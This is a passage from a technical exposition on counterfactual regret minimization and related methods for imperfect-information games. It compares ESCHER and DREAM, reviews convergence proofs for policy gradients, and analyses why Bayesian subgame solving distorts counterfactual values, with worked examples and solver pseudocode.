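ESCHER also replaces the payoff at the end of the game with a learned value function. This function estimates the value of each action at the actual history h, which the training program can see even though the player cannot. At each infoset the game visits, the regret for action a changes by q(h, a) − u(h), where q(h, a) is the value of taking a and u(h) is the value of following the current strategy. If the value function is exact, the average change over many sampled games is

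Q₁(I) × r(I, a)

Since Q₁(I) never changes, the scaling rule applies. With a sampling policy that enters half the time, the regrets for L and R at player 1's last choice would change by 0.0625 on average instead of 0.125, but their ratio would be the same.

The constant still affects how many samples the algorithm needs. In full CFR, multiplying the updates by a small constant shrinks the learner's regret bound in the same proportion, so the bound on the unscaled regret stays the same. In ESCHER, a single visit can change the regrets by the full range of payoffs, however rare such visits are. McAleer and colleagues therefore prove a high-probability bound that grows with 1/Q₁ at the least visited infoset. This bound is smallest when the sampling policy visits all infosets equally often, which their experiments approximate by choosing actions uniformly at random. The bound also worsens in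 proportion to the error of the learned value function.

Their main comparison is with *DREAM* (2020), which combines outcome sampling with neural networks. DREAM subtracts learned predictions, known as baselines, from the payoffs to reduce variance. Its sampling policy changes along with the strategy, so it has to keep the importance correction. McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the regret estimates over the first five iterations in hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex. They also tested two hybrids, which add one feature of DREAM to ESCHER:

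| Game | ESCHER | With DREAM's baseline | With the importance correction | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark hex, 4 × 4 | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark hex, 5 × 5 | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Part of this gap is only a difference in scale, because ESCHER estimates Q₁(I) × r(I, a) and DREAM estimates r(I, a). Dividing every estimate at an infoset by the same small constant raises both the variance and the average, and regret matching on a stored table would still produce the same strategies. A neural network is more sensitive to scale because it fits all infosets at once, and a few targets in the millions can outweigh the rest.

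The results without neural networks fit this explanation. With exact value functions and stored tables, ESCHER, DREAM and plain outcome sampling had similar exploitability in Leduc poker (a small test game), Battleship and liar's dice, although their variances differed by orders of magnitude. McAleer and colleagues conjecture that the variance is harmful when training networks.

In the larger games they could not compute exploitability, so they played ESCHER against DREAM and against neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to respond to its opponents' average past strategy. ESCHER was about level with both at phantom tic-tac-toe, beat both at 5 × 5 dark hex, and won more than 90% of its games against each at dark chess. The dark chess result is less impressive because the two losing programs did no better against a random opponent than random play would. The networks received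 only the current observation, so none of them could be expected to play well. DREAM also trained on fewer batches than in the other games, to avoid running out of memory.

### Action values and counterfactual values

Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and reward, usually works with action values. An action value is the expected payoff of an action given that the player has reached the decision. At an infoset I, the action value V(I, a) is the counterfactual value divided by C(I), as Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) show in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*.

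The two are equal if only the player's own moves determine whether play reaches I, as in a deterministic environment with a single agent. They differ most when the opponent or chance rarely makes the moves needed to reach I.

Liu and colleagues add a third quantity, the trajectory action value, which multiplies the action value by the full reach, including the player's own. It is what a program estimates by averaging the payoffs of games played with the current strategies, with no correction for how it reached the infoset. For L at player 1's last choice in the small game, the three values are:

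| Player 1's card | Own reach | Action value | Counterfactual value | Trajectory action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Policy-gradient methods change each action's probability according to how much the change would raise the expected payoff of the whole game. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the slope for action a at I is own reach times v(I, a), which is the trajectory action value. The plain method therefore includes the own reach that CFR leaves out. In the earlier example where player 1 always exits, the slope at the last choice is zero, so the method would never increase the probability of L.

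Srinivasan and colleagues originally concluded that the regret of two kinds of policy gradient grew only with √T, and later corrected this. Each local learner's regret stays low when weighted by own reach, but that does not limit the unweighted sum of counterfactual regrets. For example, suppose an action gains 1 in every odd iteration, when own reach is 0.1, and loses 0.1 in every even iteration, when own reach is 1. The weighted gains and losses cancel, but the counterfactual regret grows by 0.9 every two iterations.

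Their other method follows the slope of each infoset's own value, which amounts to weighting counterfactual regrets by 1/C(I). It has the same problem, because C(I) changes with the opponent's strategy. The corrected bounds contain a term that grows linearly with the number of iterations, so they no longer show that average regret goes to zero. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proof using the fact that strategies change more slowly as the step size falls, but found a counterexample in a slowly shrinking oscillation. They do not know how often such sequences occur in practice. In two-player Leduc poker, their methods eventually came about as close to equilibrium as neural fictitious self-play, although one variant seemed to level off.

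### Convergence without the weight

CFR needs consistent weights because it adds up differences from many iterations. A method that only picks the current best action does not need them, since C(I) multiplies the values of all actions at an infoset equally. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (Schulze, 2023) uses this in a form of fictitious play, an older method in which players respond to each other's average behaviour. At every infoset, the program adds one to the count of the action with the highest value against the current averages. The new strategy is the counts divided by the number of iterations. The algorithm uses neither counterfactual reach nor own reach as a weight. Schulze proves convergence in two-player zero-sum games by adapting a proof for ordinary fictitious play.

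The policy-gradient method of Liu and colleagues does combine information from many iterations. Their proof writes the counterfactual value as m(I) times whichever value the program uses. The factor m(I) is 1 for counterfactual values, C(I) for action values, and 1 divided by own reach for trajectory action values. By the scaling rule, a constant m(I) would cause no trouble. Liu and colleagues keep it nearly constant and offset what change remains, using three devices:

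- Every action keeps a minimum probability, so no reach falls to zero and m(I) stays within fixed limits.
- Learning rates rise with depth in the tree. Since m(I) depends only on moves made before I, it changes slowly compared with the strategy at I.
- A regulariser, which is a penalty with strength τ, pulls each strategy towards a fixed solution.

In the proof, the changing weight contributes a term at each infoset equal to the distance from that solution multiplied by

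[mᵗ(I) − mᵗ⁻¹(I)] / η(I) − τCᵗ⁻¹(I)

where η(I) is the learning rate at I. If m(I) changes slowly enough, the penalty outweighs the change and the expression is negative, so the term does no harm.

If the program visits every infoset in each iteration, the result holds for all three kinds of value. For a program that samples single games, Liu and colleagues prove the result for trajectory action values. They weight the penalty at each infoset by the full reach, so that sampled games also estimate the penalty correctly. The sampled update still divides by the probability of the one action just taken. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022) shows that this division cancels in softmax policy gradient, which computes probabilities from exponentials of learned scores. The division remains in neural replicator dynamics, a closely related method, so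 its updates vary more.

The guarantee is for the best iterate, meaning that at least one of the T strategy pairs comes close to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Finding that pair requires checking exploitability during the run. Its strategies are also slightly exploitable in the original game, by an amount roughly proportional to τ. The method doesn't compute an average strategy, so it doesn't need the own-reach weights in CFR's average. In tests on four small games, repeated 100 times, it had lower exploitability than outcome-sampling versions of CFR and CFR+ in all four. These tests used the same learning rate at every infoset, although the theorem requires different ones.

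Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, prove the stronger result that the last strategy pair approaches equilibrium. Their result covers behaviour strategies. Earlier guarantees of this kind for regularised policy gradients applied to whole plans or to the sequence form, as Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. The required numbers of iterations and sampled games are polynomial in the desired accuracy, the amount of exploration, the number of actions and 2 to the power of the tree's depth.

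Kalogiannis and Farina's proof uses the slope of a player's expected payoff rather than regret. The payoff is not linear in the action probabilities, so a slope of zero might in general mark a point that is not the best response. They show that this cannot happen if every infoset has a minimum reach. With a penalty added, the size of the slope also bounds how far a player can be from the best response. The players then update in turn with unequal step sizes, so that the faster one nearly reaches a best response before the slower one moves much.

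To guarantee the minimum reach, each player occasionally picks one of their own infosets at random at the start of a game and makes the moves that lead there. If player 1, who has four infosets in the small game, does this in 10% of games, they enter with A at least 2.5% of the time. In the example where player 1 otherwise always exits, the slope for L at the last choice with A is then at least 0.025 × 0.75 = 0.01875 instead of zero.

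One of their three methods, natural policy gradient, rescales the slope in a way that cancels the reach. Its update, before a final step that keeps the strategy within the permitted limits, is

πᵗ⁺¹(I, a) ∝ πᵗ(I, a)^(1 − ητ) × exp(η Vᵗ(I, a))

where π is the player's strategy, η is the step size and V includes the penalty. This is close to Hedge with unweighted action values, except that the exponent 1 − ητ makes older values gradually fade.

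Policy gradients also compete well in practice. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025) compared deep-learning methods by exact exploitability in five large games. Over more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on CFR, fictitious play and a related approach did not outperform generic policy gradients. The methods differ in much more than the weight, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The results also concern neural networks, and for games small enough to store a strategy as a table, Kalogiannis and Farina still describe the efficiency of CFR methods as unmatched.

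### What the problem itself requires

Counterfactual reach consists of a total, C(I), and the way that total is divided among the histories in I. The total does not affect which action is best at I. CFR's proof needs it only because CFR adds up regrets from iterations in which C(I) was different. Methods that control these changes in other ways can do without the total, but unlike CFR with regret matching, they have to tune step sizes, force exploration and usually accept a slightly altered equilibrium.

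CFR's exclusion of a player's own reach also comes partly from its proof. The problem itself requires that a player keep learning at infosets they currently avoid. CFR achieves this by leaving own reach out of the regrets, and policy gradients achieve it by keeping own reach above zero.

Every method needs the division among histories. At player 1's last choice in the small game, this division determines how likely player 2 is to hold X, and therefore whether L or R is the better action. A program that plays from the deal gets this probability right automatically, because the two histories in the infoset come up in the correct proportions. A solver that starts at the last choice has to get those proportions from somewhere else.

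## What goes wrong when earlier player moves become a chance move

A game needs a single starting point, and the subgame at player 1's last choice has four, one for each pair of cards. The usual remedy is to put one chance move in front of them. It draws one of the root histories, and play continues from there under the original rules. If the solver knows how both players have played so far, the natural probabilities for the draw are the reach probabilities, divided by their sum:

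q(g) = P₁(g) × P₂(g) × P_c(g) / Z

Here g is a root history and Z is the sum of P(g) over all root histories. The result is the Bayesian subgame. Kubicek and colleagues use the word "Bayesian" in their paper on test-time learning, while Kubíček and colleagues call solving this subgame unsafe subgame solving. Kovařík and colleagues call it the value-solving subgame. They define it for the whole trunk at once by turning every decision above the subgames into a chance move, then show that a single chance draw can replace all those moves.

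Under the usual strategies in the small game, player 1 always enters with A and enters with B a quarter of the time, while player 2 continues with X half the time and always continues with Y. Then Z is 0.46875, and the draw follows the normalised joint range. With either card, player 1 faces X one third of the time, as in the full game, so a solver used only to find the best action here correctly returns L. The construction is also convenient because any algorithm for games with hidden information can solve the resulting game.

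This problem affects only algorithms that treat a player's own moves differently from everyone else's. CFR normally leaves the probabilities of player 1's moves out of player 1's counterfactual reach, but the Bayesian subgame treats player 1's earlier moves as chance moves, so CFR includes their probabilities.

### The extra factor

Let h be a history that follows the root history g, and let C(g→h) be the probability of the moves that player 2 and chance make between the two. In the full game, player 1's counterfactual reach at h is

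C(h) = P₂(g) × P_c(g) × C(g→h)

In the Bayesian subgame, the chance factor at g is q(g) and neither player has moved yet. Player 1's counterfactual reach is therefore

C_sub(h) = q(g) × C(g→h) = [P₁(g) / Z] × C(h)

By perfect recall, P₁(g) is the same for every root history in one of player 1's infosets. Call that root infoset J. Each of player 1's later infosets follows from only one such J, so the factor comes out of the sum over histories:

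v_sub(I) = [P₁(J) / Z] × v(I)

The same factor appears in the value of every action at I, and so in every regret. For player 2 the factor is P₂(J) / Z. If player 1 chooses L with both cards, the small game gives these values:

| Player and card | Own reach | Factor | True counterfactual value | Value in the Bayesian subgame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, A | 1 | 2.133 | 0.25 | 0.533 |
| Player 1, B | 0.25 | 0.533 | 0.25 | 0.133 |
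| Player 2, X | 0.5 | 1.067 | −1.25 | −1.333 |
| Player 2, Y | 1 | 2.133 | 0.3125 | 0.667 |

The true values for A and B are equal, but in the Bayesian subgame A's value is four times B's only because player 1 entered four times as often with A.

Player 1's two values in the last column add up to 0.667 and player 2's to −0.667, as they must in a zero-sum game with a single starting point. Multiplying 0.667 by Z gives 0.3125, this subgame's contribution to player 1's expected payoff in the full game. The true counterfactual values add up to 0.5 for player 1 and −0.9375 for player 2. These totals do not cancel because each player's values are calculated as if that player had aimed for the subgame.

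A solver can also leave just one player's reach probability out of the draw. To re-solve player 1's strategy, *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* draws root histories in proportion to P₁ × P_c and multiplies all payoffs by the sum of these weights. This keeps player 2's counterfactual values on their original scale, but player 1's counterfactual values still include player 1's reach probability.

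### When own reach is zero

Now suppose player 1 never enters with B, and everything else stays the same. Z falls to 0.375. The draw picks A,X one third of the time, A,Y two thirds of the time, and never picks a history with B.

With A, the value of L is 0.25 / 0.375, or 0.667, and regret matching soon settles on L. With B, CFR multiplies every payoff by zero, so L and R both have a value of zero and their regrets never change. Player 1 still chooses each of them half the time after a million iterations. The value of B at the root of the subgame is also zero.

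A trunk solver that uses this result values entering with B at zero and exiting at 0.1, so it keeps exiting. But entering and then choosing L is worth 0.25 against player 2's current strategy. The mistake persists because own reach stays at zero, so the next solve of the subgame gives zero again.

The subgame value for B has the wrong weight and comes from an untrained strategy. These are separate errors, and restoring the correct counterfactual reach afterwards fixes only the first. If player 1 plays L and R half the time each, entering with B gives 0.125, half of what is available. That is still better than exiting in this game, but if the payoff for exiting were 0.3 instead of 0.2, its counterfactual value would be 0.15, and player 1 would wrongly exit even with the corrected weight.

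In the equilibrium of the small game, player 1 exits with both cards, because player 2 can always stop with X, and then entering earns nothing. The false zero therefore does no lasting damage to player 1's strategy, but it can damage player 2's. Player 2 learns to stop with X only because player 1 enters and then wins 4, so the less player 1 enters, the less player 2 learns to stop. If player 1 gave up entering with both cards too early, player 2 might still continue with X half the time, and an opponent who always entered and chose L would earn 0.5 instead of 0.2. The Bayesian subgame also could not be set up, since Z would be zero and every probability in the draw would be zero divided by zero.

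A milder form of the problem occurs when a player's own reach is very small. If player 1 enters with B one time in a thousand, choosing R instead of L with B loses 0.25 in counterfactual value but only about 0.0007 in the Bayesian subgame. A solver that stops once its total error in that subgame is below 0.001 could leave the mistake uncorrected.

### When the factor cancels and when it does not

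If both ranges are fixed and every entry is positive, the factor P₁(J) / Z is a positive constant at each infoset. By the scaling rule, regret matching then produces the same strategy in every iteration as it would with the true counterfactual values. The average strategy is also the same. Own reach starts at 1 instead of P₁(J) at the root of the Bayesian subgame, but P₁(J) is a constant factor in both the numerator and the denominator of the average, so it cancels.

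So a program that solves one subgame with CFR, plays the move it finds and discards the values loses nothing by merging the factors, provided the opponent played as the ranges assume. An opponent who played differently in the trunk may be able to exploit the result, but keeping the factors separate would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the assumed range.

Even when every own reach is positive, passing the subgame values to another solver can cause errors. Multiplying them by Z returns them to the scale of the full game, which gives 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B. The figure for B still includes player 1's entry probability of 0.25 as a factor. Because it is below the 0.1 for exiting, a learner in the trunk would enter with B less often, which would lower the next figure further. In general, the figure for B is 0.25 times the entry probability, so it exceeds 0.1 only if player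 1 already enters more than 40% of the time. The learner moves towards always entering if it starts above 40% and towards never entering if it starts below, although player 2 plays the same way in both cases. Multiplying by Z / P₁(J) instead would recover the true value, but only if P₁(J) is positive.

The factor also does damage if the ranges change between iterations, because the learner then adds up regrets with inconsistent weights. For example, suppose that player 1 enters with both cards in the first iteration, while player 2 continues with X one time in ten and always with Y. In the second iteration, the players use the familiar strategies from the start of this section. The advantage of L over R is:

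| Iteration | True value, either card | Bayesian subgame, A | Bayesian subgame, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.15 | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Second | +0.25 | +0.533 | +0.133 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.261 | −0.139 |

The true totals favour L with both cards. In the Bayesian subgame, player 1 would choose L with A but R with B, even though the opponent and payoffs are the same for both cards. This happens because player 1's low entry probability in the second iteration reduces the weight of the evidence for L with B.

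Finally, learners that respond to the size of regrets are affected even when the ranges are fixed and positive. Suppose the solver uses Hedge with a step size of 1, and the familiar strategies stay fixed. With the true values, L leads R by 0.25 per iteration, so after five iterations Hedge plays L 78% of the time with either card. In the Bayesian subgame, it plays L 94% of the time with A and 66% with B. Both learners move in the right direction, but the one for B moves a quarter as fast as the one for A, so a step size that suits one card will suit the other badly.

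### Reachable and counterfactual optimality

Kovařík and colleagues study these failures in depth-limited solving, where a solver runs CFR only in the trunk and replaces the subgames with a value function. The value function takes the current trunk strategies and gives a number for each history at the bottom of the trunk, so these numbers may change in every iteration.

A value function is useful if its numbers correspond to good play below the trunk. Take some way of playing there, and call it optimal at an infoset if the player who owns the infoset cannot raise its infoset value by playing differently from then on. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish three standards by the infosets at which this must hold:

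| Standard | Infosets where play must be optimal | Sufficient information about the trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Those with positive reach | The reach of each whole history |
| Counterfactual | Those with positive counterfactual reach | Each player's range |
| Universal | All | The probability of each history within each infoset |

When player 1 never enters with B, the infoset for B has zero reach but a counterfactual reach of 0.375. Any play there satisfies reachable optimality, but counterfactual optimality requires L.

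An equilibrium of the Bayesian subgame guarantees only reachable optimality. Suppose player 1 could raise the value of infoset I at the bottom of the trunk by δ. Changing their play from I onwards affects nothing elsewhere, so their expected payoff in the Bayesian subgame would rise by

P(I) × δ

No such rise is possible in an equilibrium, so δ must be zero wherever P(I) is positive. Where P(I) is zero, the product is zero however large δ is, so the equilibrium condition doesn't limit the mistake. This is true for any method of finding the equilibrium. For example, linear programming could return L, R or any mixture for B, since they all give player 1 the same total.

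Kubíček and colleagues point out the same freedom in subgames that give the opponent an extra choice at the start. An equilibrium of such a subgame may include irrational play in parts of the subgame that it never reaches. Those parts can still come up often in the full game, even when the opponent plays an equilibrium of the full game.

The last column of the table shows that the Bayesian subgame also starts with too little information. If player 1 exits with both cards, all four histories have a reach of zero whatever player 2 does. But the counterfactual value of L is 0.25 if player 2 continues with X half the time and −0.15 if they do so a tenth of the time. Player 2's range differs between these two cases, but the four reach probabilities are the same.

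Running CFR on the lower part of the game is one way to get counterfactually optimal values, but Kovařík and colleagues warn against running it on the Bayesian subgame itself. Treating the trunk strategies as chance moves would in effect discard every history that a player could reach only by deviating. CFR has to run in the full game without updating the trunk or, equivalently, in the subgame with the reach factors kept separate. An alternative they take from Burch's thesis is to solve the Bayesian subgame first, then substitute a best response at infosets that a player could have reached but did not. This does not change the opponent's values. If player 1 never enters with B, histories with B have no weight in player 2's counterfactual reach, so player 2's values do not depend on what player 1 would do there.

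Counterfactually optimal values are enough for CFR in the trunk to converge. Kovařík and colleagues prove this by showing that the procedure is a case of CFR-D, the decomposition algorithm of Burch, Johanson and Bowling, which already has a convergence proof.

CFR does not need the universal standard, because the infosets that standard adds come up only if both players deviate, and their counterfactual reach is zero. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) likewise call the value of such a position irrelevant, in a footnote to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Universal optimality matters more for methods like minimax search, which uses the value of every position in a game such as chess. To compute a universally optimal solution, Kovařík and colleagues add a little random play to the trunk strategies, solve the Bayesian subgame, and take the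 limit as the randomness shrinks. The random play gives every infoset positive reach at each step. They describe their choice of uniform randomness as somewhat arbitrary.

### The "go mad" game

Kovařík and colleagues use a two-round game to show how reachably optimal values can mislead CFR. The first round is a variant of matching pennies in which both players choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins 1 if both choose tails and 1 + ε if both choose heads, where ε is a small positive number. Player 2 wins 1 if the choices differ. Both choices then become public. In the second round, only player 1 acts, and either does nothing or goes mad, which gives 1,000 points to player 2.

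Going mad is never a good move. In the only equilibrium, player 1 does nothing in the second round, and both players choose heads with probability 2 / (4 + ε), just under one half.

Let the trunk be the first round. The value function assumes that player 1 does nothing after any choice that they currently make with positive probability, and goes mad after any choice that they currently never make. It is reachably optimal, because madness occurs only where the reach is zero. The first two iterations of CFR are:

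| Iteration | Current play | Player 1's values | Player 2's values | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both choose heads half the time | Heads ε/2, tails 0 | Heads −ε/2, tails 0 | Player 1 heads, player 2 tails |
| 2 | Player 1 heads, player 2 tails | Heads −1, tails −999 | Heads −1 − ε, tails 1 | No change |

In the first iteration, player 1 makes both choices with positive probability, so the value function gives correct values, without any assumption of madness. Heads is slightly better for player 1, because of the ε, and slightly worse for player 2. Each player's regret is therefore positive for one choice and negative for the other, so regret matching makes both strategies pure.

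In the second iteration player 1 is losing 1 point per game. Switching to tails would match player 2's choice and win 1. But player 1 now never chooses tails, so the value function gives tails a value of 1 − 1,000 = −999, as if player 1 would go mad afterwards. The regret for tails falls by 998 instead of rising by 2. Player 2 is winning and has no reason to change. Every later iteration is the same, so after T iterations player 1's average strategy plays heads with probability 1 − 1/(2T).

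Player 1 therefore ends up choosing heads almost every time. The game's value is close to zero, but player 1 loses nearly 1 point per game to an opponent who chooses tails. More iterations make this worse. Switching to CFR+ would not help, because it would reset the regret for tails to zero each time but the regret for heads would stay positive, so player 1 would still never try tails.

This value function uses the worst possible action wherever any action is allowed, and a real solver might not do that. But CFR run literally on the Bayesian subgame would fail in the same way. If player 1 never chooses tails, the regrets after tails never change, so player 1 would do nothing half the time and go mad half the time. The expected payoff after two tails would be (1 − 999) / 2 = −499, and player 1 would still avoid tails, as with any value below −1.

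### What the Bayesian subgame still gets right

Even the "go mad" value function gives the correct expected payoff for the players' current strategies. When player 1 always chooses heads and player 2 always chooses tails, it gives −1. The expected payoff is a sum over histories weighted by their full reach, so false values at unreached histories are multiplied by zero. Kovařík and colleagues prove that with any reachably optimal value function, this sum equals the value of the Bayesian subgame, the payoff player 1 would get if both players kept their trunk strategies and played optimally afterwards.

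Reachably optimal values also preserve equilibria. If the value function is evaluated again whenever a player changes their trunk strategy, the pairs of trunk strategies from which neither player can gain by changing their own are exactly the trunk parts of the full game's equilibria.

The proof uses only the value of the Bayesian subgame. If a pair of trunk strategies belongs to an equilibrium, that value is the value of the full game. When player 1 alone changes their trunk strategy, player 2 can still follow the equilibrium strategy to the end, so player 1 cannot gain. Conversely, suppose neither player can gain from a change. Each player could switch to the trunk part of an equilibrium strategy and secure at least the value of the game, so each must already get at least that much, and exactly that much because the game is zero-sum. Player 2 cannot lower player 1's payoff with any other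 trunk strategy, so player 1's trunk strategy can be extended to a full strategy that guarantees the value of the game. The same holds for player 2.

CFR can fail despite this result because it does not re-evaluate the value function for each possible change in strategy. If player 1 switched from heads to tails, tails would have positive probability, the value function would return values without madness after it, and player 1 would win 1. The pair of heads and tails is therefore not an equilibrium by the test above. But CFR compares the two choices using the values for the current trunk strategies, under which tails is worth −999.

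Kovařík and colleagues call a strategy a naive best response if it is best according to the current values. Two trunk strategies that are naive best responses to each other always extend to an equilibrium when the values are counterfactually optimal, but may not when the values are reachably optimal. Player 1's heads and player 2's tails are a counterexample. Depth-limited fictitious play can fail on reachably optimal values for the same reason.

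Preserving equilibria is a weak guarantee. Kovařík and colleagues consider a black box that returns the same number, the value of the Bayesian subgame, at every history at the bottom of the trunk. This preserves equilibria, but it also gives every action the same value, so all regrets are zero and CFR never leaves its starting strategy. A method that compares complete trunk strategies can still use this value. Kovařík and colleagues suggest evolutionary search, which keeps the strategies that earn the most and modifies them slightly. They also mention a depth-limited form of information-set Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method without convergence guarantees, but recommend it only as a quick baseline.

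Replacing earlier player moves with a chance move loses information about how a player's expected payoff would change if that player reached the subgame more often. In the small game, let a and b be the probabilities that player 1 enters with A and with B. If player 2's strategy stays fixed and player 1 then chooses L, the subgame contributes 0.25a + 0.25b to player 1's expected payoff. With a = 1 and b = 0, the contribution is 0.25 whether player 1 plans to choose L or R with B. Raising b to 0.01 adds 0.0025 if player 1 chooses L with B, and nothing if player 1 chooses R. The counterfactual value for B under L is this rate of change, 0.25, which we cannot calculate from the total at b = 0 alone.

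Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this relation in their paper on ReBeL, a program that learned poker and liar's dice by combining self-play with search. They treat the value of a subgame as a function of the players' probabilities over their private information. Player 1's infoset values then give the function's slope with respect to player 1's own probabilities. The function can have kinks, where more than one slope is valid, so the infoset values there may depend on which equilibrium the players use.

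Like the Bayesian subgame, ReBeL's subgames begin with a draw from the joint distribution over histories. But the infoset values its search requires leave out the player's own probabilities. Each value is the most the player could earn from that infoset, given the other players' probabilities and an equilibrium strategy for them. For card B this value is 2/3 even if player 1 never enters with it, and multiplying it by the counterfactual reach of 0.375 gives the correct 0.25.

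## Running CFR in a subgame from supplied ranges

To start CFR partway through a game, a solver needs player 1's range, player 2's range and the chance factors from the rules. In the Bayesian subgame, these are multiplied into a single chance draw, so each player's values are weighted by that player's own reach. A solver that stores them separately can leave each player's own range out of that player's values, as CFR does with the player's own reach when it starts from the deal.

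### The algorithm

The pseudocode below traverses the public tree, whose nodes are public states. Each vector has one entry for each piece of private information a player could hold, such as a poker hand. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors.

```
solve(S, range1, range2, T):
    own1 = range1 with every zero replaced by 1
    own2 = range2 with every zero replaced by 1
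    repeat T times:
        walk(S, player 1, own1, range2)
        walk(S, player 2, own2, range1)
    return the average strategies

walk(s, p, own, opp):
    if the game ends at s:
        return the vector with entries Σ_j W(i, j) × opp(j)
    if chance reveals a public card at s:
        return the sum of walk(s', p, own, opp) over the outcomes s'
    σ = regret matching at every infoset of the player who acts at s
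    if p's opponent acts at s:
        return the sum over a of walk(sa, p, own, opp ⊙ σ(a))
    for each action a:
        v(a) = walk(sa, p, own ⊙ σ(a), opp)
    v = Σ_a σ(a) ⊙ v(a)
    for each action a:
        regret(a)  += v(a) − v
        average(a) += own ⊙ σ(a)
    return v
```

W(i, j) is the payoff to player p when p holds i and the opponent holds j, multiplied by every chance probability since the start of the full game. If several histories fit the same pair, W(i, j) is the sum of their weighted payoffs. *Revisiting Game Representations* (Kovařík, Milec and colleagues, 2021) calls W the chance-weighted utility.

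The code adapts a tree walk for complete games from *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012). The original walk initialises both vectors to ones, because every reach probability is 1 before anyone has moved. A subgame solver initialises them to ranges instead.

The opponent's vector determines a player's values and regrets, while the player's own vector only weights the average strategy. If a hand's entry in the player's own vector started at zero, the average for that hand would be zero divided by zero. Replacing the zero with 1 avoids this and changes nothing else, because with a fixed range any positive starting number cancels from the average. The other player's values are still computed from the true range, including its zeros.

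### Why this equals CFR with a frozen trunk

Kovařík and colleagues describe this procedure as equivalent to running CFR on the whole game without updating the trunk. To see why, take a history h in the subgame that follows the root history g. In the whole game, player 1's counterfactual reach at h is

P₂(g) × P_c(g) × C(g→h)

where C(g→h) covers the moves of player 2 and chance after g. In the subgame, the opponent's vector starts at P₂(g) and picks up player 2's later moves on the way down, and W supplies all the chance probabilities, including those before g. The product is the same.

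If the two runs use the same strategies below the trunk in one iteration, they compute the same values and regrets there, and so use the same strategies in the next. Both start with uniform play, so their strategies there match in every iteration. The whole-game run also updates other subgames, but no history passes through two subgames, so those updates don't affect this one.

### The small game again

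In the small game, multiplying the payoffs by the chance factor of 0.25 makes W for L equal to 1 against X and −0.25 against Y, whichever card player 1 holds. For R it is zero. With player 2's range of 0.5 and 1, L has a counterfactual value of

1 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

with A and with B. From the second iteration on, player 1 plays L with both cards, and the walk returns 0.25 for each.

Suppose player 1 never enters with B. Player 1's range becomes 1 and 0, but player 1's walk uses only player 2's range to compute values, so it still returns 0.25 for both cards. A learner in the trunk can therefore learn that entering with B is worth more than the 0.1 for exiting. Player 2's values do change, from −1.25 to −1 with X and from 0.3125 to 0.25 with Y, because player 1 now arrives less often.

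The procedure works even when player 1 exits with both cards. The Bayesian subgame does not exist then, but player 2's range is still 0.5 and 1, and L is worth 0.25.

### Vectors on the public tree

A walk visits each public state once, no matter how many hands the players could hold. This works because a player's action probabilities do not depend on the opponent's hidden cards, so one multiplication covers every opposing hand.

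As the program descends the tree, it changes only the acting player's vector. It then weights the returned value vectors by σ at the updating player's decisions and adds them without weighting everywhere else.

According to *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the no-limit hold'em programs DeepStack and Libratus both used vector forms of CFR. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues proved that the vector form produces the same strategies as a walk through individual histories. They also timed both on a no-limit hold'em subgame that starts after the last public card, with every hand equally likely and a reduced set of bets.

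With five cards face up, a player can hold any of 1,081 hands, and 1,070,190 pairs of hands have no card in common. The subgame has 61,000,831 histories, which works out as one root plus all those pairs at each of 57 public states. The vector form makes 57 visits where the ordinary form makes 61 million. On a single processor thread, the results were:

| Version | Time for 1,000 iterations | Memory |
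|---|---|---|
| Individual histories, tree stored | 5.48 hours | 22 GB |
| Individual histories, tree rebuilt as needed | 25.75 hours | 292 MB |
| Vectors, all pairs of hands compared | 2.89 minutes | 736 MB |
| Vectors, hands sorted by strength | 1.42 minutes | 526 MB |

The vector form was roughly two hundred times as fast as the faster ordinary version. This was mostly because it needed about a hundredth as many value updates to reach the same exploitability, and better programming explains little of the gap.

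### Comparing hands without comparing every pair

The expensive step is at the end of the game, where each of a player's n hands seems to need a comparison with each of the opponent's n hands. In poker the program can avoid this by sorting the hands from weakest to strongest. At a showdown, a hand's value depends only on how much of the opponent's range is weaker and how much is stronger:

v(i) = m × [weaker(i) − stronger(i)]

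where m is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance factor.

Suppose the opponent's hands, from weakest to strongest, have reaches of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If we ignore shared cards, the third hand beats a total of 0.7 and loses to 0.4, so its value is 0.3m. For the fourth hand, the program adds 0.1 to the total for weaker hands and subtracts 0.4 from the total for stronger hands, which gives 0.8m. One sweep in each direction covers all the hands, and hands of equal strength count toward neither total.

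The players cannot hold the same card, so each total must leave out any opposing hand that contains one of the player's own cards. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, keep three sets of sums for this: the opponent's total reach, the reach of all hands containing each card, and the reach of each individual hand. If a player holds cards c and d, the total reach of the hands the opponent could have is

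total − card(c) − card(d) + hand(c, d)

The last term adds back the hand made of both cards, which the formula has subtracted twice. In a four-card deck there are six two-card hands, and each card appears in three of them. If all six have a reach of 1, the formula gives 6 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, which is correct because the other two cards make only one hand.

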